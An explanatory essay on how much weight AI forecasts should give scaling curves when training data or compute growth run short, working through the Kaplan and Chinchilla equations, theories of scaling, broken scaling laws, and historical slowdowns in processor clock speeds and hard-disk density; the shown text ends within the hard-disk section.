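# How much weight scaling curves deserve in AI forecasts when their inputs run short

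## Scaling curves, their inputs and forecasting weight

A scaling curve is a fitted relation between a technology's performance and the amount of some input used to make it. In artificial intelligence the input is most often computing power ("compute"), and the best-studied curves relate compute to how accurately a language model predicts text. Researchers fit these curves to small training runs and use them to estimate what a larger run will achieve. Forecasters extend them further to estimate how capable AI systems will be in two, five or ten years.

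That second use works only while the input keeps growing and the relation holds. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the field, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But the models also need human-written text, which is finite, and developers have moved part of their effort away from the kind of training that the original curves describe. How much forecasters should still trust the curves depends on several things that people often lump together as "scaling".

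### Loss, and where the compute goes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". If a model that has read the first three words gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2, its loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of about 0.7, which is better because it is lower. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

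Loss has a floor above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. The part of the loss above that floor is the reducible loss.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes it as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits the RL stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, for example on long reasoning before it answers.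 A developer with more compute can therefore put it into pretraining, RL or inference, but pretraining loss reflects only the compute spent on pretraining.

### The power laws of 2020

The modern use of scaling curves for language models goes back largely to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. (The lead author is the same Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic.) They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss turned out to follow a power law in each input. For compute, C, the fit was

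L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant whose value depends on details such as how the text divides into tokens. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, which is one reason people are so ready to extend it with a ruler.

Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, a cut of 3.4%, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. Doubling the parameters alone cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data alone by about 6%. These returns are small, but the relations held across eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and more than two in data, and the team saw no bend in the curves at the upper end.

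Each scaling law describes loss as a power law in one input, and it holds only as long as the other inputs are not the bottleneck. When inputs run short, this condition matters more to a forecaster than the exponent does. If a developer holds the data fixed and keeps enlarging the model, the returns shrink.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their own scaling laws would contradict each other. Under their method for allocating compute efficiently, the amount of training data grew slowly with compute (C), about as C^0.26. By the law for data, loss could then fall no faster than about C^−0.03, but by the law for compute it would fall as C^−0.05. The two predictions cross near 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (one petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), with about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. The team put the uncertainty at a factor of ten either way.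 The laws had to break down at or before that point. The team had no theory from which to derive them, and without one, they wrote, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". They also left open whether a lower loss would improve results on useful tasks. Later researchers revised the allocation method, notably with the Chinchilla equation of 2022, which gives data a much larger share of the compute.

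### Three questions that often pass for one

Someone who announces that scaling is over may mean that loss no longer falls with compute as the curve predicts. They may mean that compute is growing more slowly. Or they may mean that a further drop in loss no longer buys much that anybody wants. These are separate claims, and a rough identity shows how they fit together:

capability gain per year = (gain per unit of loss) × (drop in loss per tenfold increase in compute) × (tenfold increases per year)

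A time trend, which plots performance against calendar date, shows only the product of three factors. The first is the practical value of a step along the scaling curve, the second is the slope of the curve, and the third depends on budgets, chip factories and power supply.

Suppose that reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 and that compute grows fourfold a year. After a year the reducible loss stands at 4^−0.05, or 0.933, of its old value, a drop of 6.7%. Now let the growth of compute slow to twofold a year. The annual drop becomes 3.4%. The time trend has halved, yet every new model still lands exactly on the old curve. On a chart by date there is a kink, and on a chart by compute there is none. (The 2020 team fitted the exponent to the whole loss. Applying it to the reducible part is a simplification, and the halving does not depend on it.)

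This is why Raschka, on seeing OpenAI's plot of loss by release date, wanted the same plot against training compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A chart by date cannot show which factor changed. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. If that is right, the faster decline mostly reflects when OpenAI applied those gains, and extending the steeper line would be a mistake.

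The worked example also assumes constant methods, but real developers improve theirs. A better network design or cleaner data acts like extra compute because it lets them reach the same loss with less. If methods improved threefold a year, to take an illustrative figure, fourfold annual growth in compute would count as twelvefold, and twofold growth as sixfold. Slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold would then shrink the annual drop in reducible loss from 11.7% to 8.6%, so the time trend would slow by about a quarter instead of a half.

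That sum treats methods and compute as independent, which is probably too optimistic. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, one network design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Where methods behave like this, a developer whose compute grows more slowly also gains less from new methods, and the slowdown moves back towards a half.

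Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect across 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used the loss of each model's underlying pretrained model and its release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. At a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models as a group.

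So about half of the progress in that sample came from something other than lower loss, and the identity above needs a second term for it. Nineteen models and one linear fit are weak evidence for the exact share, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models. It is much safer to conclude that a second term exists, since GPT-4o and o3 are closed models and differ in just this way. Even an accurate forecast of next year's loss would therefore not be enough to predict next year's capabilities.

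### What "running short" can mean

The simplest way for an input to run short is to run out. For text, the relevant measure is the number of unique tokens, which are pieces of training text counted once no matter how often the model trains on them. A developer who has used every suitable page from a source can train on those pages again, but cannot get new ones from it.

Compute is more likely to run short in a milder sense, by growing more slowly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. The leading developers have been growing faster than chip production. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. They can outpace chip production because much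 of the world's AI compute still belongs to others. Epoch AI points out that once a few companies hold most of it, their growth will depend much more directly on total chip production. A fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year is plausible.

How fast an input appears to grow also depends on the unit used to measure it. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period. A forecaster who thinks progress now comes from inference will see a faster-growing input than one who counts raw operations.

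An input can also become more expensive per unit. Text that experts write to order costs far more than text from the open web. Compute, however, has become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rose 3.5-fold a year while training compute rose fivefold, which implies that the price of a unit of compute fell by about 30% a year. Total costs still rose, and they can exceed what a company can afford even if every input gets cheaper per unit.

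Several things can happen when an input runs short. The mildest is slower movement along the same curve, as in the worked example. A break is a lasting change in the slope or form of a curve or trend, in either direction. It helps to specify whether the scaling curve or the time trend has broken. Slower growth of compute breaks the time trend but leaves the scaling curve unchanged. If the scaling curve breaks, the next tenfold increase in compute improves performance less, or more, than the last one did. In a renewal, progress resumes after a shortage because a new input or method has replaced the scarce one. The old curve may then still be accurate but of little use, because developers get most of their gains elsewhere.

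*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) finds an upward break in the trend on three of its four capability measures when reasoning models arrived in 2024. The break coincided with heavier use of RL and inference compute. It is harder to tell whether this was also a renewal, with a new input taking over from one that had run short, because that requires an earlier shortage. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. This is consistent with pretraining having stalled and something else taking over, but equally consistent with OpenAI having enough text and putting its effort elsewhere.

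### Forecasting weight

Forecasting weight is the share of a forecast that rests on extending the curve rather than on other evidence, such as the state of supply or the history of similar technologies. In the simplest case, it is the curve's weight in a weighted average. If the extended curve gives a 6.7% drop in reducible loss next year and the other evidence suggests 3.4%, a forecaster who puts a weight of 0.7 on the curve predicts a 5.7% drop. Few forecasters write the weight down, but anyone who extends a line through past points and then lowers it a little has implicitly chosen one.

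The right weight depends on what the forecast is about. One example is the conditional forecast that reducible loss will fall by about 11% if compute grows tenfold and nothing else becomes the bottleneck. This forecast depends only on the slope of the scaling curve, which researchers can measure in controlled experiments. A tenfold increase is also small compared with the range over which the 2020 relations held, so the curve deserves most of the weight here. Kaplan still recommends using loss in this way, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

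Forecasting when a model will reach a given loss requires an estimate of how fast compute will grow. Compute rises tenfold in 20 months if it grows fourfold a year, and in 40 months if it grows twofold. The scaling curve doesn't help to choose between these rates, so the forecast date depends mostly on evidence about money, chips and electricity. Even an exactly correct curve may be only a small part of the basis for a forecast that AI systems will be able to do a particular job by 2030, because that also depends on how much a given drop in loss improves performance at the job and how much RL and inference compute will add at the same loss.

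A reasonable reply is to ignore the inputs and extrapolate the trend over time. Developers who run short of one input spend more on another, so the product of the inputs may be steadier than any single input. This approach assumes that substitutes will appear about as fast as they have in the past, an assumption with a mixed track record in other technologies.

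## What the equations predict when one input stops growing

A curve that relates loss to compute alone cannot show what a shortage of text costs. For that, a forecaster needs an equation with a separate term for each input. The usual choice comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses to

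L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The equation is named after Chinchilla, the model that the team built to test its conclusions. L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, each of which the model sees once. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The parameter term, A / N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained. The data term, B / D^β, is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. A and B scale the two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast the terms shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

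### A floor that model size cannot remove

If D stops growing, the data term becomes a constant, and a larger model can shrink only the parameter term. As N grows without limit, the loss approaches E + B / D^β from above.

For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the parameter term is 406.4 / (10^12)^0.34, or 0.034, and the data term is 0.084, so the loss is 1.808. Training it takes about 6 × N × D operations, or 9 × 10^25.

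Now suppose the developer gets ten times the compute but no new text. Using all the compute to train a model with ten trillion parameters lowers the loss by 0.018. With enough text, the developer could have used the same compute to multiply both parameters and tokens by about 3.2, lowering the loss by 0.034. A second tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a further 0.008 if the text is fixed and 0.024 if there is enough. The shortage therefore removes almost half the improvement from the first tenfold increase and about two thirds from the second. Even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.034 from the starting point, the same as a single tenfold increase in compute with enough text.

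These numbers are small next to the total loss of 1.808, but most of that is E, which nobody can remove. Balanced spending cuts the remaining 0.118, the reducible loss, by 29%, and spending on parameters alone cuts it by 16%.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) calls scaling one input resolution-limited when the other is effectively unlimited, and variance-limited when the other stays at a finite level. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considered the variance-limited case of little practical relevance because developers were still increasing both inputs, but made an exception for a future in which data runs short.

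### Two fits to the same experiments

The calculation depends on the accuracy of its constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original results, so they recovered 240 of the losses from the colours of the dots in a published chart, to a precision of about 0.01. Their estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the data term at 15 trillion tokens is 0.032 instead of 0.084.

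Two mistakes in the original paper explain the difference. The paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and restoring the missing digits brings the data term down to 0.072. The fitting program also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The original team confirmed this.

| Drop in loss | Hoffmann and colleagues, published constants | Besiroglu and colleagues |
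|---|---|---|
| First tenfold compute, parameters only | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| First tenfold compute, both inputs | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Second tenfold compute, parameters only | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Second tenfold compute, both inputs | 0.024 | 0.014 |

With the new constants, the developer loses 17% of the gain from the first tenfold increase because its data is fixed, compared with 46% under the published constants. The refit is more believable because it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches two other methods in the original paper and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published constants imply about 70. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is roughly in balance if the right ratio is 20, but badly short of data from the start if it is 70.

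Even with the better fit, the example requires a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the amount it assumes. For a model at the upper end of both experimental ranges, the two sets of constants predict losses of 2.05 and 2.06. For the trillion-parameter model, they predict 1.81 and 1.88. Much of the difference comes from E, the loss floor, which rose by 0.12 in the refit, more than the whole data term at 15 trillion tokens. Over a limited range, a high floor with a data term that shrinks fast predicts nearly the same losses as a low floor with a data term that shrinks slowly.

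Fits to other collections of text give a data term similar to the refit's. The constants in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for a set of web pages called C4, give 0.034 at 15 trillion tokens. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted their equation to models of up to 600 million parameters trained on another corpus, and their constants give 0.031. But those constants also give a parameter term of 0.082 for the trillion-parameter model. Putting the entire tenfold increase into parameters would then lower loss more than spreading it over both inputs, and the data shortage would do no harm at first. This result shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the model in the example is more than a thousand times larger than any they trained, and their 95% interval for E runs from 1.0 to 1.6.

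The advice to grow parameters and data together is better supported than the estimated size of the floor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). When α and β are nearly equal, as they are in the refit, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes. A developer can therefore know the right proportions without knowing how much worse a model will be if it departs from them.

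The form of the equation is also open to doubt. It adds a term for limited model size to a term for limited data, so the predicted benefit of a larger model is the same whether data is scarce or plentiful. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that this form has little theoretical support and often fits worse than the alternatives. They prefer to fit a separate curve at each fixed amount of data, with its own floor and exponent. This method still gives a floor for each amount of data, but no simple formula for predicting the floor at untested amounts.

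Tests on held-out training runs support part of this complaint. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla equation described the original experiments well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions for larger runs became less accurate as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) compares the equation with a form in which the two inputs interact. On one collection of runs, the interacting form cut the error inside the fitted range by almost half, from 0.77 to 0.41, but far outside the range the errors were practically the same, at 2.46 and 2.32. When both were fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection of runs, the interacting form was much more accurate far outside the range. The choice of equation therefore matters, but a close fit inside the range is weak evidence of accuracy far outside it.

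### Why loss follows a power law at all

A theory that explained the scaling curve could also predict where it ends. The 2020 scaling laws came without such a theory, but *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020), which shares an author with that work, soon proposed one. In this theory, a network first reduces its input to the features that matter for prediction. These features vary along d dimensions, and the space they form is called the data manifold. The network then uses its parameters to divide this space into small cells and makes a simple approximation inside each.

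If each cell has side s, filling the d-dimensional space takes about s^−d cells, so N grows as s^−d. A straight-line approximation inside a cell has an error proportional to s², and the loss depends on the square of that error, so it scales as s⁴. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), which means it falls more slowly as N grows when the data has more dimensions.

High dimension also makes the power law last longer. Halving the side of every cell takes 2^d times as many parameters, and Sharma and Kaplan expect performance to change smoothly over at least that range. The 2020 exponent for parameters, 0.076, corresponds to a d of about 53, and 2^53 is about nine quadrillion. If that were right, no developer would reach the end of the range by building bigger models. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 corresponds to a d of about 12, however, and a factor of only 3,500 or so. (The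 exponents differ so much partly because the 2020 fit had no term for the floor, an omission that Barkeshli and colleagues find can understate exponents by more than half.)

The theory did well in experiments where small networks learned to imitate random networks with a known number of inputs. It is harder to judge for language models. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90, while the 2020 exponent implied 53. They had derived 4/d only as a lower limit on the exponent, so the measurement is consistent with their theory, but the theory doesn't determine the exponent. They expected the power law to end when a finite dataset led to overfitting or when the loss reached the entropy of the data. They also raised the possibility that the manifold is shaped like a pancake, with a thin dimension that only very large models can resolve. Progress would then change pace once models began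 to resolve that dimension.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead of geometry. They assume that prediction depends on a long list of separate facts and skills, called quanta, and that a model learns the most frequently useful ones first. The kth skill on the list is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). After a model has learned the first n, the remaining loss is the sum over all the rarer ones, which is proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and loss falls as N^−α.

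A model needs to see some minimum number of examples before it learns a skill, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much text to learn. With D fixed, skills below some frequency appear too rarely for any model to learn, however large it is, so the shortage of data produces a floor here too.

The derivation makes the data exponent equal to α / (α + 1), where α is the parameter exponent, so the data exponent is always the smaller of the two. The apparent support for this in the published Chinchilla exponents came largely from a faulty fit. That fit gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, roughly matching the predicted 0.25 for data, but the refit gives 0.37 for data where the derivation predicts 0.26.

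Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, but the average over all of them followed a smooth power law. The evidence from real language models is weaker. The loss on most tokens fell gradually, and the team said its riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. When they grouped a small model's predictions by the skill involved, the frequencies fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicted a slope of −1.08.

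If the theory is right, the curve continues only as long as the unlearned skills follow the same pattern of frequencies. Nobody can check that before a model learns them. A developer can also change the pattern by adding text in which a rare skill is common, and the old curve would then no longer apply.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent without fitted constants. They reason that a model trained on a small dataset can use only the last few words before the one it has to predict, because correlations between distant words are too faint to detect in a small sample. With more data, the model can use earlier words too. They measured how fast those correlations fade with distance and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context lengthens. The predicted exponent is the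 second rate divided by twice the first. It closely matched the learning curves of models they trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. Those datasets are small compared with 15 trillion tokens, and the theory assumes that both measured patterns continue at longer distances.

All these accounts explain scaling by some regularity in the data, and *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling curve from the frequencies of words. Barkeshli and colleagues show that scaling can occur without such regularity. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points with random connections. Neither the graph nor the walks contained any power law, yet loss still fell as a power of parameters and of data. A straight line on logarithmic axes is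 therefore poor evidence for any one mechanism, and a forecaster who doesn't know the mechanism cannot calculate where the line will bend.

### Breaks that earlier data may not reveal

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, put the bends into the equation. With a single break, it reads

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

where x is the input and y the measure of performance. Well below the break at d₁, the last factor is close to one and the curve is an ordinary power law with slope c₀. Well above it, the slope is c₀ + c₁. The constant f₁ sets how gradual the change is, a is the limit that performance approaches and b sets the height of the curve. Every further break adds another factor with three more constants.

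With enough breaks, the equation can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit proves little. Caballero and colleagues therefore held back the largest runs and tested how well each formula predicted them. Their equation was the most accurate on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the runners-up. The equation can also follow curves in which performance gets worse before it gets better, which neither an ordinary power law nor a sigmoid (the S-shaped curve that researchers often fit to reinforcement learning) can do.

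The broken form's advantage was much smaller for language model loss. It was more accurate for three of five models, but a plain power law with a floor was already accurate to within 0.2% on all five. Breaks mattered more for performance on particular tasks. For moderate extrapolations of pretraining loss, the plain power law deserves more trust than the overall percentages suggest.

Their experiment on four-digit addition shows how little warning there can be before a scaling curve changes sharply. They trained a small transformer on between 144 and 1,008 examples, averaging over a thousand runs at each size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples, but the formula predicted the rest of the curve only when they included results from training sets of at least 720. When they removed all noise by simulating the curve from its own equation, they still needed points up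 to 415, practically at the break. More careful measurement therefore has limited value, because the data before a sharp break contain almost no trace of it.

When data is fixed, the Chinchilla equation predicts that the loss curve will bend as models grow, because the parameter term eventually becomes smaller than the constant data term. With 15 trillion tokens, this happens at about 70 billion parameters using the published constants and at about a trillion using the refit, so a forecaster can expect the bend and still misplace it by a factor of 15. The equation can't predict breaks caused by a new training method or a thin dimension of the data manifold, because it has no term for either.

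Researchers now use broken curves for pretraining too. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) models the loss as a floor plus two power laws of compute with different exponents, which describes a change of slope within the measured range. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats the uncertainty beyond the measured range as inherent and criticises methods that produce a single best curve.

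### Methods whose benefit grows with compute

The constants of a scaling curve also depend on how the models are built. If a new method saved the same share of compute at every scale, forecasters could measure the saving on small models and shift the whole curve. But if the saving grows with scale, small experiments will understate it or miss it entirely.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The widening gap fits poorly with Sharma and Kaplan's expectation that exponents depend little on the type of network, although their theory allows for a design that finds a lower-dimensional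 manifold.

Most other innovations depended much less on scale. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and reversed four improvements made since 2017, including changes to how it represents word order. The older version needed more compute but had nearly the same exponent. Most of the improvements they tested separately saved less than a factor of two, and the combined savings were smaller than the product of the individual ones. The other scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's allocation of compute to Chinchilla's, which matters more in larger runs because the two recommendations differ more as compute grows.

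An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute, and attributed 88% of that, on a logarithmic scale, to the two scale-dependent changes. This share is much less certain than the measured gap between 7.9 and 29, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters and they extrapolated to larger scales. But if the true share is at least half as large, much of what looks like a steady stream of better methods was older methods becoming more effective as compute grew.

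Davidson describes two ways to measure a year's progress in methods, and the difference between them matters when compute stops growing. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so efficiency appears to have risen a little over threefold. But with only the 2025 amount of compute, the 2026 methods would match what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The gain at constant compute is therefore 2.5-fold, which is the relevant figure for a period in which compute barely grows.

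Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, because he thinks AI companies measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The correction is larger for estimates that cover a decade. The 22,000-fold figure comes from years when compute also grew enormously, so a forecaster who extended that rate of improvement into a period of flat compute would predict too much progress.

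## Four earlier technologies: processor speed, hard disks, oil and solar panels

An equation fitted to past training runs doesn't account for substitutes that haven't been invented yet, so it is little help in judging whether one will arrive in time. Older technologies offer some evidence. Processor clock rates, hard disk capacity, American oil production and solar panel prices all followed regular curves for decades, and each ran short of something. Solar prices started falling again within about four years. Oil production took 38 years to turn around, disk capacity resumed growing at a slower rate, and clock rates never returned to their earlier growth rate.

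### Processor speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock rate is the number of steps it takes per second. *Issues in the Future of Computing* (DeBenedictis, 2008) reports that microprocessors had doubled in performance every 18 months since the early 1980s. Much of the gain came from faster clocks, which sped up existing programs without their being changed.

Faster clocks depended on voltage falling in step with transistor size, as *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V the voltage and f the clock rate. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and V² by a factor of k². A smaller transistor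 also switches faster, so f can rise by a factor of k. Power per transistor therefore falls by a factor of k², but k² times as many transistors fit on the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With k = 1.4, a chip gets about twice as many transistors and a clock 40% faster, and needs no better cooling. Without this scaling, adding ever more transistors would eventually have melted the chip, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out.

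Chip designers ran out of room to lower the supply voltage. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage. When designers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold as well, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows roughly tenfold or more for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. That ratio is set by the thermal energy of the electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor. Dennard and colleagues had noted in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour fails to scale. This hardly mattered for thirty years, because leakage was a small share of total power. By the mid-2000s the share was large, and designers stopped lowering the supply voltage at around one volt.

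Under this formula, if V stays fixed while k = 1.4 and the clock speeds up as before, the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation of chips. Even at a constant clock rate, it rises by 40%.

Chip makers and their suppliers published a joint 15-year forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the 2001 edition's forecast for clock rates, which rise from 1.7 GHz (billion cycles a second) in 2001 to 5.2 in 2005, 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010, 19.3 in 2013 and 28.8 in 2016. Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004, and the company cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. In 2016 its mainstream flagship ran at 4.0 GHz, about a seventh of the forecast for that year.

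The roadmap committees had grown more optimistic shortly before the break. The 1999 edition's target for 2005 was 4.15 GHz, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), so the committees raised it by a quarter in the next full edition. They did expect growth to slow, from 32% a year before 2005 to about 17% after 2007, but the actual slowdown was much greater.

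They also wrote in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) that traditional scaling was running into the limits of its materials. They coloured red every target that no known manufacturing method could meet, called the result the "Red Brick Wall", and told readers that it would be a serious mistake to treat all the numbers as certain. The numbers reached a wider public than the warning. Ray Kurzweil printed a chart of clock speeds in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, traces the points for 2001 to 2016, most of them projections, to the roadmap's 2002 update.

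The roadmap's design chapter, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), gave three reasons why clock rates could not keep doubling with each generation, and *System Drivers* (2005) gave four. The roadmap did not add the limit on a chip's total power to the list until 2007, three years after clock rates had flattened. In an April 2008 talk at New Mexico State University, DeBenedictis of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, said that a "paradigm shift" had become apparent about six months earlier.

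The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the move to parallel processors to limits on power. The council's data also show weaker gains after 2004 for programs that run as a single sequence of steps, and vendors' plans at the time gave no reason to expect a recovery.

Computing performance recovered when designers replaced one fast processor core with several slower ones. Lowering both clock rate and voltage by 20% cuts a core's power to 0.8³ of its earlier level, or about half. Two such cores use about the same power as one old core and do 1.6 times the work, provided the work divides between them. But if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Graphics processors (GPUs) take this approach much further. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022 that many developers used to train AI models,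 runs at under 2 GHz, slower than a desktop chip of 2004, but has almost 17,000 arithmetic units.

### Hard disks

A hard disk stores bits as magnetised patches on spinning platters. As manufacturers packed the patches more densely, the cost of storing a byte fell by 30 to 40% a year until 2010, according to the storage engineer David Rosenthal on DSHR's Blog (2016). The trend is named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate.

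Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, extended the trend to 2020 to judge whether any other kind of memory could displace disks by then. They assumed that density would keep growing by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would hold more than 40 terabytes (TB) in 2020 and cost about $40.

Eleven years of growth at that rate multiply capacity by 40, so the projection of 40 TB in 2020 starts from a drive of about 1 TB. In November 2014, The Register (2014) reported that typical 2.5-inch drives held 500 GB a platter, so a two-platter drive still held 1 TB. Reaching 40 TB by 2020 from there would have required growth of 85% a year. In 2020 the largest two-platter drives of this size held about 2 TB, a twentieth of the projection, and disk storage cost roughly $20 a terabyte instead of the projected $1.

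The physical obstacle was again heat. Each bit occupies a cluster of magnetic grains, and smaller bits need smaller grains. A grain holds its direction reliably only if the energy needed to flip it is at least about 60 times the thermal energy around it. That energy is proportional to the grain's volume and to the material's magnetic hardness, so halving the volume requires doubling the hardness. But a harder material needs a stronger field to write, and the write heads were close to the strongest field they could produce.

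Engineers knew the limit and had a remedy in mind, heating each spot with a laser while writing to it. The remedy took far longer than they had hoped, and Seagate did not announce 30 TB drives based on it until January 2024. In the meantime, manufacturers refined the old methods and put more platters in each drive. A trade report that DSHR's Blog quoted in 2016 forecast 20 TB drives by 2020 without the new technology, and manufacturers shipped them that year in the larger 3.5-inch size. That four-year forecast worked well because forecasters had already accepted the slower pace.

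The slowdown began in 2010, according to a 2014 review of prices by Preeti Gupta, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz. But it could have been mistaken for a temporary effect of the October 2011 floods in Thailand, which destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity, as DSHR's Blog recounts, and made prices jump. By 2014, storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied.

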